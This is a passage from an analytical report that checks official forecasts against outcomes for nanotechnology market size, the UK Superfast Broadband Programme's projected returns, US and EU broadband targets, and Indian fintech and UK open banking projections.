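Forecasts of the market's size varied just as much as estimates of its size at the time. In a table that Japan's Cabinet Office took from the OECD, forecasts for the mid-2010s range from BCC's $27 billion to Lux's $3.1 trillion.

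### A drug dose with 10 cents of nanomaterial

In Cientifica's own example of its method, a dose of a drug that sells for $100 might contain a tenth of a gram of nanomaterial that costs 10 cents. Cientifica counted the whole $100, known as enabled-product revenue, which is 1,000 times the sales of the nanomaterial.

Suppose a company sells 10 million such doses a year. Enabled-product revenue is then $1 billion and nanomaterial sales are $1 million. If the company spends $40 per dose on goods and services from other firms, its gross value added is $600 million. If an older version of the drug without the nanomaterial would have sold equally well at $90, the nanomaterial added $100 million to the company's sales. A forecast of a $1 billion "nanotechnology market" would be exactly right if measured by enabled-product revenue and 1,000 times too high if measured by nanomaterial sales.

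Adding up many products inflates the figure further, though only slightly in Lux's case. Its total combined nanomaterials, intermediate goods such as coatings and memory chips, and finished goods such as cars, so it counted the nanoparticles in a car's coating three times. This added little because finished goods made up most of the total. For 2010, Lux expected sales of about $3.6 billion for nanomaterials and roughly $1,500 billion for the whole chain.

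Counting the full price of the finished product as nanotechnology revenue matters far more. It also inflates growth, because when a manufacturer replaces one small part with a nanoscale version, the product's entire sales move into the nanotechnology market at once. Berger's example is a laboratory device for testing blood. If the tiny channels inside it shrink from micrometres to nanometres, analysts can add the whole value of blood testing to their total, even though hospitals may be buying the same number of tests at the same price.

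Evidence from Lux's 2004 report is consistent with this. The number of manufacturing jobs involving nanotechnology did not rise that year, and the Council's committee thought companies had probably moved existing workers to the new products.

Analysts of other technologies can count the same products. The Parnin study includes mRNA vaccines as nanotechnology, and a study of biotechnology would also include them. The European study of biotechnology similarly credited it with the full value of pigs that were fed enzymes. The same car could count towards the markets for nanotechnology, batteries and AI. If analysts count a product's full price towards every technology it needs, the markets add up to far more than customers spend.

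### Was the forecast right?

The NSF's forecast was about right for revenue from nano-enabled products, with a signed log error close to zero. Lux found that these products brought in more than $1 trillion worldwide in 2013, according to PCI Magazine's *Market Report on Emerging Nanotechnology Now Available*. That year is in the middle of the NSF's window of 2011 to 2016.

The forecast may have been less accurate than this suggests, because Roco did not state whether the trillion was in 2000 prices. If it was, the 2013 figure would have to be about $1.35 trillion to match, and "more than $1 trillion" may fall short of that. The NSF was also publicising a test of its own forecast, and the test came from a firm whose earlier estimates the Council's committee had been unable to check.

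Lux's estimates also grew unevenly. Roco put the market at $30 billion in 2000, and reaching $1 trillion in 2015 at a steady rate would take growth of about 26% a year. At that rate, the market would have been roughly $76 billion in 2004. Lux's figures for that year were far from this, at $158 billion with established nanotechnology and under $13 billion without it. Its 2009 estimate of $254 billion was almost exactly what steady growth would have produced, and Roco cited this as a sign that the forecast still held. To pass $1 trillion in 2013, the market would then have had to grow by 41% a year. Companies may have adopted nanotechnology that quickly, or Lux may have begun to count more products.

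Lux's own forecast was less accurate than the NSF's. Lux forecast sales of $2.6 trillion in 2014. If sales were $1 trillion in 2013 and grew by another 41%, they would have reached about $1.4 trillion. The forecast was about 1.8 times that estimate, a signed log error of about +0.6, although the error is smaller if 2013 sales were well above $1 trillion. Lux had meanwhile raised its forecast to $2.9 trillion.

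The NSF's $1 trillion would have been far too high as a forecast of nanomaterial sales. BCC expected nanomaterials to sell for $19.6 billion in 2015, about a fiftieth of the NSF's figure. The growth rate in BCC's later edition implies about $35 billion for nanomaterials, tools and devices together, or a twenty-ninth. The signed natural log errors are +3.9 and +3.4. BCC published both editions before 2015, so these errors compare one forecast with another, but more recent estimates are also far below $1 trillion.

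GII Research's *Nanotechnology Market by Material Type* estimates the world market at $21.0 billion in 2025, while Global Insight Services' *Nanotechnology Market Analysis and Forecast to 2034* puts it at $6.2 billion in 2024. A third report, *Nanotechnology*, gives $20.6 billion for the US alone in 2024, almost the same as GII's figure for the whole world. These estimates come from companies that sell market reports, and none should carry much weight individually, but none suggests that the narrowly defined market is anywhere near a trillion dollars.

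The NSF never forecast nanomaterial sales, so readers who took "nanotechnology market" in the ordinary sense misread its forecast. Their mistake was partly understandable, because the NSF eventually used the term itself.

### What value added would show

Measuring gross value added instead of sales would remove part of the overstatement. Lux expected the products in its $2.6 trillion forecast to account for $920 billion of value added, or about 35 cents per dollar of sales. At that ratio, $1 trillion of sales in 2013 would mean roughly $350 billion of value added, less than half a percent of world GDP that year.

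In 2003, Roco made the trillion-dollar figure look larger by saying it was about 10% of the US economy. This compares worldwide sales with one country's value added, so it would overstate nanotechnology's importance even if all the products were American.

The $350 billion is still an upper limit in one respect, because it covers all the value that the makers of these products added, including the assembly of the car and the clinical trials of the drug. To find nanotechnology's own contribution, economists would have to estimate how much less each product would have been worth without it. As a start, the National Research Council's committee suggested linking sales of nanotechnology products to data on the products they replace, but it found that few people were collecting such data.

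The U.S. nanotechnology market may have fallen short of the NSF's forecast even when chips are counted. The NSF forecast an American share of $400 billion for 2015. Seven years after that date, and after considerable inflation, the Parnin study found $268–297 billion in revenue with chips included. The forecast was 1.3 to 1.5 times that amount, or 4.8 to 6 times the amount without chips. However, the study counted only selected companies' revenue and omitted several industries that the NSF had included, so the true shortfall may be small or nonexistent.

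The Parnin study also gives a figure close to a trillion dollars, which Kiley described as nanotechnology's economic impact over the previous two decades. That total is for the United States alone and averages less than $50 billion a year.

### Should an enabling technology get credit for what it enables?

Defenders of the large numbers argue that nanotechnology is an enabling technology. At a 2003 workshop of the National Nanotechnology Initiative, the keynote speaker George Whitesides said that "the product of nanotechnology is not itself a final product" but goes into something else, such as a computer. Industry experts there thought that nanotechnology could be in nearly half of all new products within ten years. On this view, judging nanotechnology by sales of nanoparticles is like judging electricity by sales of copper wire. If a drug doesn't work without its 10 cents of nanomaterial,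 the material is worth far more than 10 cents.

The defenders can also point out that the NSF said what it was counting, since Roco wrote in 2001 that the trillion dollars referred to products that nanotechnology would affect. According to the NSF's notice, people challenged the estimate then because such products were unknown. Thirteen years later, nanotechnology was in computers, drugs and cars. This is a success for the forecast, because a sceptic in 2001 might reasonably have expected the technology to stay in the laboratory.

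Berger replies that nobody measures the market for other ingredients by the value of the products that contain them. American sales of colour pigments were about $2–3 billion a year when he wrote. Manufacturers put pigments in paint, ink, plastics, textiles, cosmetics and paper, so a "pigment-enabled" market would be worth many hundreds of billions. If pigment particles were small enough to count as nanotechnology, analysts would start to include those products, even if nothing else had changed.

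Berger also doubted that the number was useful. If nanotechnology ends up in almost everything, the market for nano-enabled products becomes roughly the market for manufactured goods, and people can learn little about nanotechnology from its size. He did not deny that the technology would be important, but he thought the trillion-dollar forecasts were an irritating way of saying that it would eventually affect most areas of life.

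The drug's nanomaterial is worth more than 10 cents if the drug depends on it. But that doesn't justify crediting it with the full $100, because the drug depends just as much on its active ingredient, the trials that showed it was safe, and the factory. The $10 difference between the new version and the old one is a much better estimate of the nanomaterial's value, though such differences are hard to measure because there is often no alternative version to compare.

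The defenders' argument is strongest for semiconductors. Kiley noted that by 2022 every competitive semiconductor product had nanoscale dimensions, and it would be hard to call a modern processor incidental to nanotechnology. Chips also make up nearly three-quarters of the Parnin study's larger estimate. But in 2004 Lux had classed microchips with features below 100 nanometres as established nanotechnology, along with alloys and zeolites. Chipmakers had been shrinking their circuits for decades before the federal initiative began, and they would presumably have passed 100 nanometres without it. Chips therefore contribute the most to the American total but are among the weakest evidence that the new technology governments were funding created a new market.

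## Did broadband bring the gains that governments forecast?

Broadband is an always-on internet connection, much faster than a dial-up telephone line. Companies build fast networks first in cities, where each kilometre of cable serves many customers, and reach the countryside later or not at all. Around 2010 several governments decided to speed up construction, and some published forecasts of the national gains. These forecasts concern the effect of public action, whereas those for biotechnology and nanotechnology concern market size. To test a broadband forecast, evaluators have to estimate what would have happened without the public money.

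The best test comes from the United Kingdom, whose government paid for a detailed forecast in 2013 and three later evaluations. Its Superfast Broadband Programme, announced in 2010, subsidised network companies to build where they would otherwise lose money. "Superfast" meant download speeds of at least 24 megabits per second (Mbps), later 30. The programme first aimed to reach 90% of homes and businesses by 2016, and in 2015 the government added money to reach 95% by the end of 2017. Officials call the contracts from before 2016 Phases 1 and 2, and the later ones Phase 3.

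### The forecast of £20 for every £1

The *UK Broadband Impact Study* (2013), which the culture department commissioned from the consultancy SQW and its partners, projected that the broadband subsidies would return about £20 of net economic impact per £1 of public money by 2024. It also projected that by then the programme would add £6.3 billion to annual gross value added, support 20,000 jobs and prevent 0.4 million tonnes of greenhouse gas emissions a year. The study described the return as unusually high for public spending but realistic, because most British firms depend on broadband.

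SQW ran its model 10,000 times with different values for the least certain inputs, and 90% of the runs gave a return of between £17 and £27 for every £1 invested. It also noted that the return would be only £6 over ten years instead of fifteen. The UK government's *The Benefits of Broadband*, a news story of 14 November 2013, made the estimate an official forecast by stating that for every £1 of investment "the UK economy will benefit by £20". It mentions neither the range nor the £6 figure.

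### How the model turned speed into money

SQW sorted the country into ten groups of areas by the density of people and firms. For each group, it projected broadband speeds to 2024 with and without the subsidies. It calculated the programme's effect as the difference between the two projections, converted into money.

SQW estimated productivity gains from the speeds that firms used, and assumed that the smallest firms would take up to ten years to catch up with each increase in the speed on offer. It also assumed that doubling the speed a firm uses raises its productivity by 0.3%, spread over three years. A firm with a GVA of £1 million that moved from 10 to 20 Mbps would gain £3,000 a year. SQW derived the 0.3% from an estimate of how much telecommunications had contributed to British productivity growth, and found that it agreed with a study of OECD countries. Because the evidence was thin,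 SQW varied the figure from 0.19% to 0.44% in its simulations.

SQW also adjusted for effects on other firms. Displacement occurs when a firm grows at the expense of its competitors. If a hotel with better internet takes guests from a hotel in the next county, national output does not grow. Multipliers work in the opposite direction, because a growing firm buys more from its suppliers and its workers spend their wages. SQW lists both adjustments among its assumptions but gives no values for them, so readers cannot tell how much growth it treated as displaced.

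Higher productivity accounted for about £5 billion of the £6.3 billion. Another £0.8 billion came from keeping jobs in very small rural firms, which SQW expected to be lost if rural connections fell behind those in towns. Home workers would add £0.3 billion by working for 60% of the time they saved on commuting, and carers and disabled people who could now take jobs at home would add £0.2 billion. SQW left out construction work, because the government could have spent the money on other building projects. It also left out the value of faster internet to households, which is not part of GVA.

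SQW assumed very high additionality, because companies had little reason to build in sparsely populated areas without a subsidy. BT, the former state telephone company, expected to need 15 years to recover its costs even with one. Nearly all the spending was due by 2016, but SQW expected about 70% of the benefits to come in the last five years of its fifteen-year forecast, when the return would rise from £6 to £20.

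### How the evaluators built a comparison

The research company Ipsos, formerly Ipsos MORI, led all three evaluations. It worked with Barrett and Koutroumpis (2018) on the first, *Evaluation of the Economic Impact and Public Value of the Superfast Broadband Programme*, which covers 2012 to 2016. Pantelis Koutroumpis had also advised SQW on its model, so he helped to test a forecast he had contributed to. Ipsos MORI finished the second evaluation in 2020. Building Digital UK (2025), the agency that runs the programme, published the third in March 2025.

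Companies chose which places received the subsidised networks, so none of these evaluations is a randomised experiment. They are quasi-experiments, which compare subsidised places with similar ones. To measure coverage, Ipsos compared the subsidised postcodes with eligible postcodes that companies had not chosen. To measure jobs, sales and wages, it compared places that got the new network early with places that got it later. If sales rose by 3% in the early places and 2% in those still waiting, the estimated effect would be one percentage point.

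Ipsos rated this design at level three in its final evaluation, *Superfast Broadband Programme* (2024), using the Maryland scale, which ranks research designs from one to five with randomised trials at the top. It warned that companies probably chose the places with the best commercial prospects, which would make the programme look more effective than it was. Covid-19 also complicated the results, since it may have made some upgrades profitable without a subsidy.

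### Additionality and displacement, step by step

The 2018 evaluation found that by 2016 the new networks had added 49,000 jobs and almost £9.0 billion in yearly sales in the postcodes that received them. But over 80% of that growth came from firms moving into those postcodes, and the places they left lost those jobs and sales.

Ipsos MORI's *Annex E*, the cost-benefit analysis for that evaluation, removes this displacement by counting only the existing workers of firms that stayed at the same address.

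| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Rise in sales per worker at firms that did not move | 0.38% |
| Applied to GVA of £38,120 per worker | £145 a year per worker |
| Multiplied by 9.6 workers per firm | £1,391 a year per firm |
| Added up over 2012–2016, with 408,000 firms covered by the end | £1,287 million |
| Minus the 40% that would have happened anyway | £772 million |
| Discounted at 3.5% a year to 2012 values | £692 million |

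The 40% in the fifth row comes from Ipsos MORI's estimate that 60% of the subsidised premises would not have had the faster network within three years without the programme. The other 40% would have had it by then anyway, so their gains don't count as benefits of the programme.

Additionality also shrinks over time. *Superfast Broadband Programme Evaluation*, Building Digital UK's summary of the first two evaluations, reports that without the subsidy, 60% of households would still have lacked a faster network after two years, but only 40% after four. For Phase 3, whose contracts went to places that were harder to reach, Ipsos put additionality at 81% after one year and 49% by the fourth, a fall of about 16% a year. If that decline continues and a network brings the same benefit every year, the subsidy accounts for roughly a third of the benefits over fifteen years, so assuming that nothing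 would have happened without it overstates its effect about threefold.

Phase 3 also shows how much smaller the gain can be once displacement is removed. Local firms' yearly sales rose by £827 million, but Ipsos estimated the national productivity gain at £8.4 million in total between 2016 and 2021. It based this on firms that did not move, whose yearly sales rose by £63 per upgraded premises. Gross value added averages 32% of sales, so the gain was £20 a year per premises. Each additional premises cost the public more than £1,200. About 93% of the premises were homes, and the nearby firms were smaller and less productive than in earlier phases.

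This method may be too strict. It leaves out the gains when a firm moves and becomes more efficient as a result, or when an efficient firm takes business from a wasteful one. Ipsos acknowledged both omissions. But the omitted gains would have to be very large to bring the results close to SQW's.

### The forecast against the outcome

The final evaluation puts the return per £1 at £1.76 to £4.57 for benefits so far, and at £1.87 to £4.70 when benefits to 2030 are included. SQW's forecast of £20 is about 4 to 11 times as high, but the comparison is poor because the final figures cover only Phase 3, whose contracts the government signed after the forecast. The evaluation's summary dates the benefits so far to 2012–2021, while its detailed table covers 2016–2022, which fits Phase 3 better.

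The forecast and the evaluation also counted different benefits. SQW had forecast only GVA, while Ipsos included the rise in house prices, which it treated as a measure of what faster internet is worth to residents. Ipsos found that the programme raised house prices by an average of £1,900 to £4,900. This increase makes up at least 97% of the Phase 3 benefits so far, and without it Phase 3 would return less than 20p per £1 even by 2030.

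*Superfast Broadband Programme* (2021), published by the renamed Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, is a closer match. It covers all three phases, but includes only the part of Phase 3 that companies had built by March 2019. The return is £3.60 to £5.10 per £1 by 2030, or £2.50 to £2.80 without house prices.

| Item | SQW's forecast for 2024 | Outcome | Forecast ÷ outcome | Where the match fails |
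|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return per £1, economic benefits only | £20 | £2.50–2.80 | 7–8 | Outcome counts benefits to 2030 and includes later contracts |
| Return per £1, with house prices | £20 | £3.60–5.10 | 4–6 | SQW did not count benefits to households |
| Return per £1, Phase 3 only | £20 | £1.76–4.57 | 4–11 | Contracts signed after the forecast; almost all house prices |
| Yearly GVA | £6.3 billion | About £0.8 billion | About 8 | Local gain in 2021, converted from £2.6 billion of sales |
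| Jobs | 20,000 | 23,700 | 0.8 | Local jobs in 2021, including those that moved |
| Emissions saved per year | 0.4 million tonnes | Unclear | – | Evaluators' methods disagree |

The forecast in the first row has a signed log error of about +2.0. The true error is probably larger, because the evaluators counted six more years of benefits. The outcome is also far outside the £17–27 range. Forecasters learn little from varying a model's inputs if its structure is wrong. Comparing the forecast with the returns on earlier public projects might have been a better check.

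The return was still high enough to pass the test that British officials normally apply, £2 of benefits per £1 of public cost. DCMS concluded that long-term economic benefits alone could justify the programme. That is a reasonable defence of the spending on Phases 1 and 2, but not of the forecast. Phase 3 passes only if the house-price estimates are roughly right. Ipsos's most cautious estimate, which counts price increases only for homes that were sold, is £0.89 to £2.11 of benefits per £1 by 2030.

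### Sales, GVA and the lucky jobs figure

The £2.6 billion of extra yearly sales in the final evaluation can't be compared directly with the forecast £6.3 billion, which is GVA. At the 32% ratio of GVA to sales that Ipsos used for Phase 3, those sales amount to about £0.8 billion of GVA, a local figure that includes business taken from elsewhere.

The national gain is smaller still. DCMS projected that productivity gains and lower long-term unemployment would add a total of £2.3–2.7 billion between 2011 and 2030, before discounting. More than half had come by 2019, leaving an average of about £0.1 billion a year for the rest of the period. SQW's £6.3 billion for 2024 is more than fifty times that yearly average and more than twice the total for the whole period.

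The jobs figures, 20,000 and 23,700, are much closer, but they aren't directly comparable. SQW forecast the jobs that the whole country would gain after displacement, while Ipsos counted jobs in the places that received the new networks. The estimate of local jobs also depends heavily on the size of those places. When Ipsos MORI's *State aid evaluation of the UK National Broadband Scheme* (2020) replaced postcodes with larger census areas, the estimated number of jobs gained by 2016 fell from 49,000 to 7,400. Presumably, many firms had moved only a short distance, so the larger areas contained both their old and new addresses. With the larger areas, the estimate was 17,600 jobs by 2018.

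The nearest national equivalent to SQW's forecast of 20,000 is the fall in long-term unemployment, which Ipsos MORI put at about 2,100 people by 2018, less than a ninth as many. The two figures are for different dates, and SQW's also includes jobs for carers, who don't usually claim unemployment benefit. But Barrett and Koutroumpis found no evidence that the programme had brought people on other out-of-work benefits into jobs, and little evidence that it had helped people find work they could do from home. The match between 20,000 and 23,700 is therefore mostly luck.

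### Did emissions fall?

SQW expected most of the emissions savings to come from business travel. It forecast that video calls would replace enough trips to save 290,000 tonnes a year by 2024, while moving firms' computing to shared data centres would save 80,000 tonnes and less commuting 40,000. It allowed for home workers heating their houses during the day and making separate trips for errands they would otherwise have combined with the commute.

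Ipsos mostly tested the smallest of these savings. Its household survey found that people in places with the new networks worked from home 0.7 to 0.8 more days a week than they would have otherwise, but spent no less time commuting. Traffic around business parks did not change measurably. An analysis of census data suggested a larger effect on travel, but the 2021 census took place during the pandemic, and the UK's statistics office advises against comparing its travel figures with those from 2011. The value of lower commuting emissions in Phase 3 could therefore be anything from zero to £703 million.

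Energy use is easier to measure. Homes and businesses both used slightly more gas and electricity after the new networks arrived, by 0.1% or less per additional connection. SQW had expected data centres to reduce businesses' energy use, but any savings may have been too small to detect among firms' other uses of electricity. Ipsos did not estimate changes in business travel, so the forecast saving of 0.4 million tonnes remains untested.

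### Why the return was so much lower

SQW's assumption that firms become 0.3% more productive each time broadband speed doubles looks sound and, if anything, cautious. Barrett and Koutroumpis report that the average fastest speed available in the subsidised postcodes rose from 20 to 64 Mbps, or about 1.7 doublings. On SQW's assumption, this should have made firms roughly 0.5% more productive. The measured gain was 0.38% by 2016, and estimates for 2018 range from 0.4% to 0.7%. In the final evaluation, Ipsos found that a 1% increase in speed raised output by 0.019%, or about 1.3% for a doubling.

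The larger mistake was in estimating how much the subsidies would increase connection speeds beyond what people would have had anyway. SQW expected faster broadband, subsidised or not, to raise firms' productivity enough to add £14 billion to GVA by 2024, or about 1% of the size of the economy in 2008. At a gain of 0.3% per doubling of speed, and leaving multipliers aside, the speeds that firms used would have to rise roughly ninefold to produce this. SQW attributed more than a third of the gain to the subsidies.

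People were slow to buy faster connections. By 2019 the programme had raised the average speed of the connections in use by only about 9 Mbps. In 2020 about half the businesses in the subsidised places reported having at least superfast speeds, compared with 40% in places still waiting for the network. Businesses that had not upgraded most often told interviewers that their existing connection was good enough.

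Broadband speeds also rose in places without the subsidy. Households in both groups of the final survey began with about 20 Mbps. Two years later, those in the programme's areas reported 116 Mbps and those in the comparison group reported 63 Mbps. The first speed is less than double the second, so under SQW's rule a firm with the same difference in speed would be expected to gain less than 0.3%.

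SQW forecast a return of £6 over the first ten years. DCMS's figures imply about £1.70 by early 2019, counting only economic benefits, so the forecast was about 3.6 times too high. The gap then roughly doubled because SQW's forecast was back-loaded, with gains growing quickly after 2019, while the evaluators expected gains to fade. Commercial networks were catching up, and the effect on sales per worker was falling by about 13% a year.

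The programme also cost less than planned, so its benefits missed the forecast by more than its return did. Contracts required companies to hand back money if building was cheaper than expected or if more customers signed up. Both happened, and DCMS expected the public cost to fall from £1.9 billion to about £0.8 billion. In Phase 1, 60% of premises took a superfast connection. This strong demand saved taxpayers money, but it also meant that many of the projects would have made money without a subsidy and that companies would have built some of these networks themselves.

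Ipsos MORI estimated that upgrading business premises returned £12.28 per £1 in the period up to 2016, compared with £1.18 for homes. The figures assume that only 7% of the premises were businesses and that each cost the same to upgrade as a home, and Ipsos MORI could check neither assumption. Even so, the figures suggest that SQW's model was more accurate for the firms it described than for a programme that mostly connected homes.

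### Targets in the United States and Europe

In the US, the best-known official number for broadband is a target, not a forecast. The National Broadband Plan, which the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sent to Congress in March 2010, called for at least 100 million homes to have affordable access to actual download speeds of 100 Mbps and upload speeds of 50 Mbps by 2020. The country had about 127 million occupied homes in 2020, so the goal covered nearly four in five.

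The US probably met the download half of the goal and missed the upload half. The FCC estimated that at the end of 2022 about 24 million Americans lived where no company offered fixed, non-satellite service with 100 Mbps downloads and 20 Mbps uploads. About 93% of the population therefore had access to such service, equivalent to well over 100 million homes. But this was two years after the deadline, and the goal called for 50 Mbps uploads. Much of the coverage came from cable television networks, which in 2020 typically offered uploads of 35 Mbps or less. The FCC's figures also rely on speeds that companies report, and do not measure whether households can afford the service.

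In 2010 the European Commission wanted every household to have access to at least 30 Mbps by 2020, and at least half of households to subscribe to more than 100 Mbps. Coverage reached just under nine in ten households, but only about a third subscribed to the faster service. The European Court of Auditors had warned in 2018, when 80% of households had coverage and 15% subscribed at the higher speed, that the EU would probably miss both targets.

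The European shortfall resembles the British one. Governments can pay companies to lay cable, but they have much less control over whether customers buy a faster service, and even less over whether it makes them more productive. Britain's programme largely achieved its coverage aims, and by 2018 officials were planning for the last 5% of premises, but SQW's £20 forecast also depended on customers buying the faster service and becoming more productive.

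## How have official fintech projections fared?

Fintech (financial technology) is software for payments, loans, savings or insurance, often sold by companies that are not banks. Officials in India and the UK have cited large numbers to promote the industry. The meaning of the best-known Indian forecast changed as officials repeated it. The British forecasts, like the broadband forecast, depended on how many people would use a service once it was available.

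### India's $150 billion

In 2021, *India FinTech*, a report by Goyal, Roongta and colleagues for Boston Consulting Group (BCG) and the industry chamber FICCI, forecast that investors would value India's fintech companies at $150–160 billion by 2025. The report described this as $100 billion of new value, which implies that the companies were worth about $50–60 billion at the start.

Pankaj Chaudhary, a minister of state for finance, made it an official forecast in June 2022, when he told an industry conference that the fintech market would reach $150 billion "in valuation" by 2025, according to IndBiz's *Fintech market valuation to reach US$ 150 billion by 2025* (2022). Lele's report on the speech for the newspaper Business Standard, *Fintech has potential to transform India's financial landscape*, compared the $150 billion with a market size of about $31 billion then. The industry had to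 grow by 69% a year to reach the forecast from that base, whereas on BCG's figures valuations had to grow by roughly 30% a year.

Invest India, the government's investment promotion agency, then dropped the word "valuation". On a web page with data up to March 2024, it gave the industry's market size as $50 billion in 2021 and about $150 billion by 2025. These figures are close to BCG's starting and ending valuations, so the agency very probably relabelled a valuation as sales. A few months later it replaced both numbers with $584 billion for 2022 and about $1.5 trillion for 2025.

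Choudhary (2024), who chairs the National Payments Corporation of India, which runs the country's instant payment system, gave another projection. In an August 2024 speech, *FinTech, AI, and Digital Payments*, he said the sector would grow from $110 billion to $420 billion in five years, or 31% a year. He did not say what the dollar figures measured.

| Source | What the figure is called | Starting value | Value for 2025 |
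|---|---|---|---|
| Goyal and colleagues | Valuation | $50–60 billion, implied | $150–160 billion |
| IndBiz, on the minister's speech | Valuation | None | $150 billion |
| Lele, on the same speech | Market size | About $31 billion in 2022 | $150 billion |
| Invest India, data to March 2024 | Market size | $50 billion in 2021 | About $150 billion |
| Choudhary | Not defined | $110 billion in 2024 | About $144 billion, implied |
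| Invest India, data to September 2024 | Market size | $584 billion in 2022 | About $1.5 trillion |

Invest India's two starting values together would mean that the industry grew nearly twelvefold in one year. A misplaced zero could explain the $1.5 trillion figure but not the $584 billion one, so the agency's staff probably switched to a source that counts something else, such as the value of loans. Invest India put digital lending alone at $270 billion in 2022. Lending $1,000 at 15% interest adds $1,000 to a company's loans but only $150 to its yearly revenue.

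The $1.5 trillion is also larger than the $1.3 trillion total addressable market that Invest India gives for 2025 on the same page. That is impossible if both figures measure sales, because the addressable market already assumes that every possible customer buys. The agency also misreported the growth in places accepting digital payments, describing a rise from 170 million to 361 million as a 34% increase when it is 112%.

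### Did any Indian version come true?

The projections of revenue almost certainly did not come true. Choudhary estimated fintech revenue for the whole Asia-Pacific region at $90 billion in 2022 and expected it to grow by 27% a year, which would make it about $184 billion in 2025. If India's $150 billion market size were revenue, India would have had four-fifths of the revenue of a region that includes China. The $584 billion figure for 2022 is more than six times the regional total for that year.

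The $1.5 trillion figure doesn't work as a valuation either, since it would be more than a quarter of the value of all companies listed on India's stock exchanges. It might be roughly right as a total of loans, assets and payments, but nobody can check that without knowing what Invest India added up.

Only the original version of the forecast could plausibly have come true. Checking it would require adding up the market value, at the end of 2025, of the same companies BCG counted. Stock markets provide that value for listed companies, but a private company's latest price dates from its last share sale, which may have been years earlier. Without that total, the valuation forecast is neither confirmed nor refuted.

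Choudhary's series is weak evidence for the accuracy of the minister's figure. One year's growth from his $110 billion gives $144 billion for 2025, within 4% of the minister's figure, but his series is itself a projection, and he listed a market research firm's report among his references. The agreement would mean little even if his 2025 figure were an outcome, because nothing shows that his series measures valuation.

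Invest India did better when it forecast a simple count. It expected that UPI, the instant payment system, could handle 1 billion payments a day by 2025. The monthly record rose from 13.4 billion in March 2024 to 15.04 billion that September, or about 500 million a day. If growth continued at that pace, the daily number would have been around 700 million at the end of 2025. The forecast would then have been about 40% too high, a signed log error of nearly +0.4. That is a fairly ordinary miss, and anyone can check it because it is clear what counts as a payment.

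Forecasters of adoption have a similar problem in choosing which population to count. In his 2022 speech, the minister said that 87% of Indians had adopted fintech, compared with 64% of people worldwide. Lele reported that other speakers at the event said more than 70% of Indians were still not using digital payments. The 87% presumably covers only people who are active online.

### The missing source of Britain's 60%

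Open banking lets customers tell their bank to share account data with an authorised app or to accept payment instructions from one. The UK's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), ordered the nine largest banks to support it, and services began in 2018. The CMA also required the banks to fund the Open Banking Implementation Entity (OBIE), now Open Banking Limited, to set the technical standards. A CMA-appointed trustee ran OBIE, so its figures are close to official.

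A forecast that 60% of the UK population would be using open banking by 2023 has been attributed to OBIE, but no OBIE document containing it has been found. It appears without a source in *Open Banking is gaining momentum in the UK* (Williams, 2022), an article by the chief technology officer of LendingMetrics, a company that sells lending software. Williams wrote only that "it is predicted", just after crediting OBIE with a count of five million users, which may be why the forecast was also attributed to OBIE.

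The closest OBIE itself came to a forecast was in early 2021, when its trustee, Imran Gulamhuseinwala, wrote in the *Trustee's Welcome* that it felt like "just a matter of time until tens of millions of users" benefited. He gave no date, so the prediction can't be scored.

A more likely source is PwC's 2018 report *The future of banking is open*, which put the "addressable" retail market at 8.1 million people in 2018, or 16% of adults. In PwC's survey, about 23% of people said they would not mind sharing a range of financial data, and the share fell to 16% after PwC allowed for those who did not bank online. PwC then applied the growth curves of tablet computers, contactless cards and European social networks to project a market of 25.5–32.7 million people by 2022, or 50–64% of adults.

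A version of PwC's press release, Midlands Engine's *More than 32 million people...*, took the highest of the three scenarios for willingness to share data and presented it as the number of possible users, though being willing to share data isn't the same as using a service. PwC itself used the same 64% on its website for the share of consumers who would be aware of what open banking meant for them. The forecast that Williams repeated could have come from rounding the range to 60% and allowing an extra year, but this is only a guess.

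OBIE did repeat PwC's revenue forecast. Open Banking's press sheet *Facts and statistics* said the sector could "quadruple its worth" to £7.2 billion of revenue by 2022. PwC's starting value was £2.3 billion, so revenue would only roughly triple. More importantly, £5.9 billion of the £7.2 billion was revenue that banks and other companies already earned and might lose to competitors, and only £1.3 billion was new.

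### How many people used it?

The forecasts were far too high by any available measure. Celent's *UK Shows How to Launch Open Banking But Not How to Go Further* cites OBIE's count of 5.8 million consumers and 700,000 businesses using open banking in December 2022. PwC's range for consumers was 4.4 to 5.6 times as high, a signed log error of +1.5 to +1.7, if its "addressable" consumers are treated as users. For small businesses, PwC forecast adoption itself, at 4.8 million by 2022, nearly seven times the outcome.

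| Date | Share of digitally active customers using open banking | Payments that month |
|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | 1 in 17 | – |
| December 2022 | 10–11% | – |
| June 2023 | 11% | 9.7 million |
| January 2024 | 13% | 14.5 million |
| March 2025 | One in five | 31 million |
| January 2026 | – | 36 million |

The December 2022 share comes from OBIE's *The Open Banking Impact Report* (2023), the January 2026 payments from Open Banking Limited's *New analysis reveals £43bn annual open banking opportunity for the UK economy* (2026), and the rest from figures Open Banking Limited (2026) has published over the years. The 60% forecast was about five times the measured 11–13%. The true ratio is probably larger, because the forecast was for the whole population and the measured share covers only people who bank online.

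A much simpler method, extending past growth in a straight line, would have predicted user numbers well. In September 2020 OBIE reported just over two million users and growth of about 160,000 a month, according to FF News' *Real demand for open banking as user numbers grow to more than two million*. At that rate there would have been about 6.4 million users in January 2023, when OBIE counted just over 6.5 million. Williams had similar data, writing that users had grown by one million in four months to five million. That pace would have led to nine million by the end of 2023. To reach 60% of the UK's 55 million adults by then, open banking would have needed to grow seven times as fast.

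### Why connections exceed users

In March 2026 Open Banking Limited announced 17.5 million "user connections". Its report *Unlocking the everyday* (2026) uses that term in the text, but under a heading about "17 million people". Connections can't be counted as people, because one person can have several.

In December 2022, according to Celent, about 3.5 million consumers used open banking data services, such as budgeting apps that read their accounts, and 2.8 million made open banking payments, such as paying a tax bill. There were 5.8 million consumers in total, so roughly half a million did both.

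People with accounts at more than one bank are a second source of double counting. OBIE built its counts from monthly returns from each of the nine banks, so a customer who connects accounts at two of them presumably appears twice. The base for the percentages seems to have the same problem. If 5.8 million consumers were 10–11% of the total, there were 53–58 million digitally active consumers, about as many as all the adults in the country, including those who never bank online. Double counting in both the user count and the base would inflate the number of people but leave the percentage roughly right.

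There are also errors in the other direction, because in 2021 about 70 smaller banks and other providers offered open banking but were not included in the nine banks' returns. Open Banking Limited may have been counting connections all along, even when it called them "users". It reported 13.3 million active users in March 2025, up 40% in a year. Another ten months of growth at that rate would give 17.6 million, almost exactly the number of connections in January 2026.

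### Was adoption late or absent?

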